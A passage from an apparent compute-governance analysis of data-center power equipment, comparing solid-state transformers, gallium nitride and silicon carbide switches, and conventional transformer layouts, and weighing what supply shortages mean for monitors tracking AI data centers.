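| 900 volts | 21 | 53 |
| 1,200 volts | 16 | 40 |
| 3,300 volts | 6 | 15 |
| 10,000 volts | 2 | 5 |

Enphase's solid-state transformer uses many small modules with 900-volt switches made of gallium nitride instead of silicon carbide, and it connects to 15 and 35 kV systems, according to Electronic Design's *Scalable GaN-Based IQ Solid-State Transformer Architecture Eyes AI Data Centers*. Using more modules adds parts that can fail and complicates the control system. If the design works at full scale, a shortage of 3,300-volt silicon carbide will not prevent companies from building solid-state transformers. Infineon also supplies the gallium nitride switches, so a monitor might learn more by tracking a few large semiconductor companies than by tracking one material.

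DG Matrix and Amperesand avoid the shortage in another way. Their first products take low-voltage input from an ordinary distribution transformer, so a site that uses them still has to buy a transformer.

### Keeping the conventional transformer

Researchers at ETH Zurich have built one of the best public prototypes of a solid-state transformer, which converts 13.2 kV to 800 V at 400 kW with 98% efficiency. But the university's own comparison, reported by Bontigui and colleagues, found that a conventional transformer with a silicon carbide rectifier can match a solid-state transformer in efficiency and function. The rectifier works at low voltage, so it doesn't need the scarce 3,300 V switches.

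The work of Bontigui and colleagues also supports this. They estimate that 82.0% of the power drawn from the grid reaches the chips today, and that this would rise to 86.9% with a central rectifier and 87.4% with a solid-state transformer. For a site with 1 GW of computing, choosing a solid-state transformer over a central rectifier saves about 6 MW, or less than $4 million a year at $70 per megawatt-hour. Solid-state transformers will initially cost $1.0 to $1.5 million per megawatt and replace equipment that costs about $0.75 million per megawatt, so the extra cost for 1 GW is $250 to $750 million.

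Operators may still pay it. Bizo says a solid-state transformer takes up less than half the space of comparable transformers and rectifiers, and a site with limited grid power could use the 6 MW to run more chips. Delivery time also matters while conventional transformers are scarce. A company racing to open a campus has good reason to value these advantages, but someone hiding a small campus does not.

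The first 800-volt sites will use conventional transformers. EEPower's *More Power More Tokens* describes a layout with two transformers in series, the first stepping 34.5 kV down to 13.8 kV and the second stepping 13.8 kV down to 480 volts, followed by a rectifier. A violator could keep using that layout, or today's alternating-current design if the racks accept it. Today's design wastes about 69 MW more per gigawatt of computing than the most efficient future design. For a 6 MW site with 5,000 H100s, the difference is at most about 0.4 MW.
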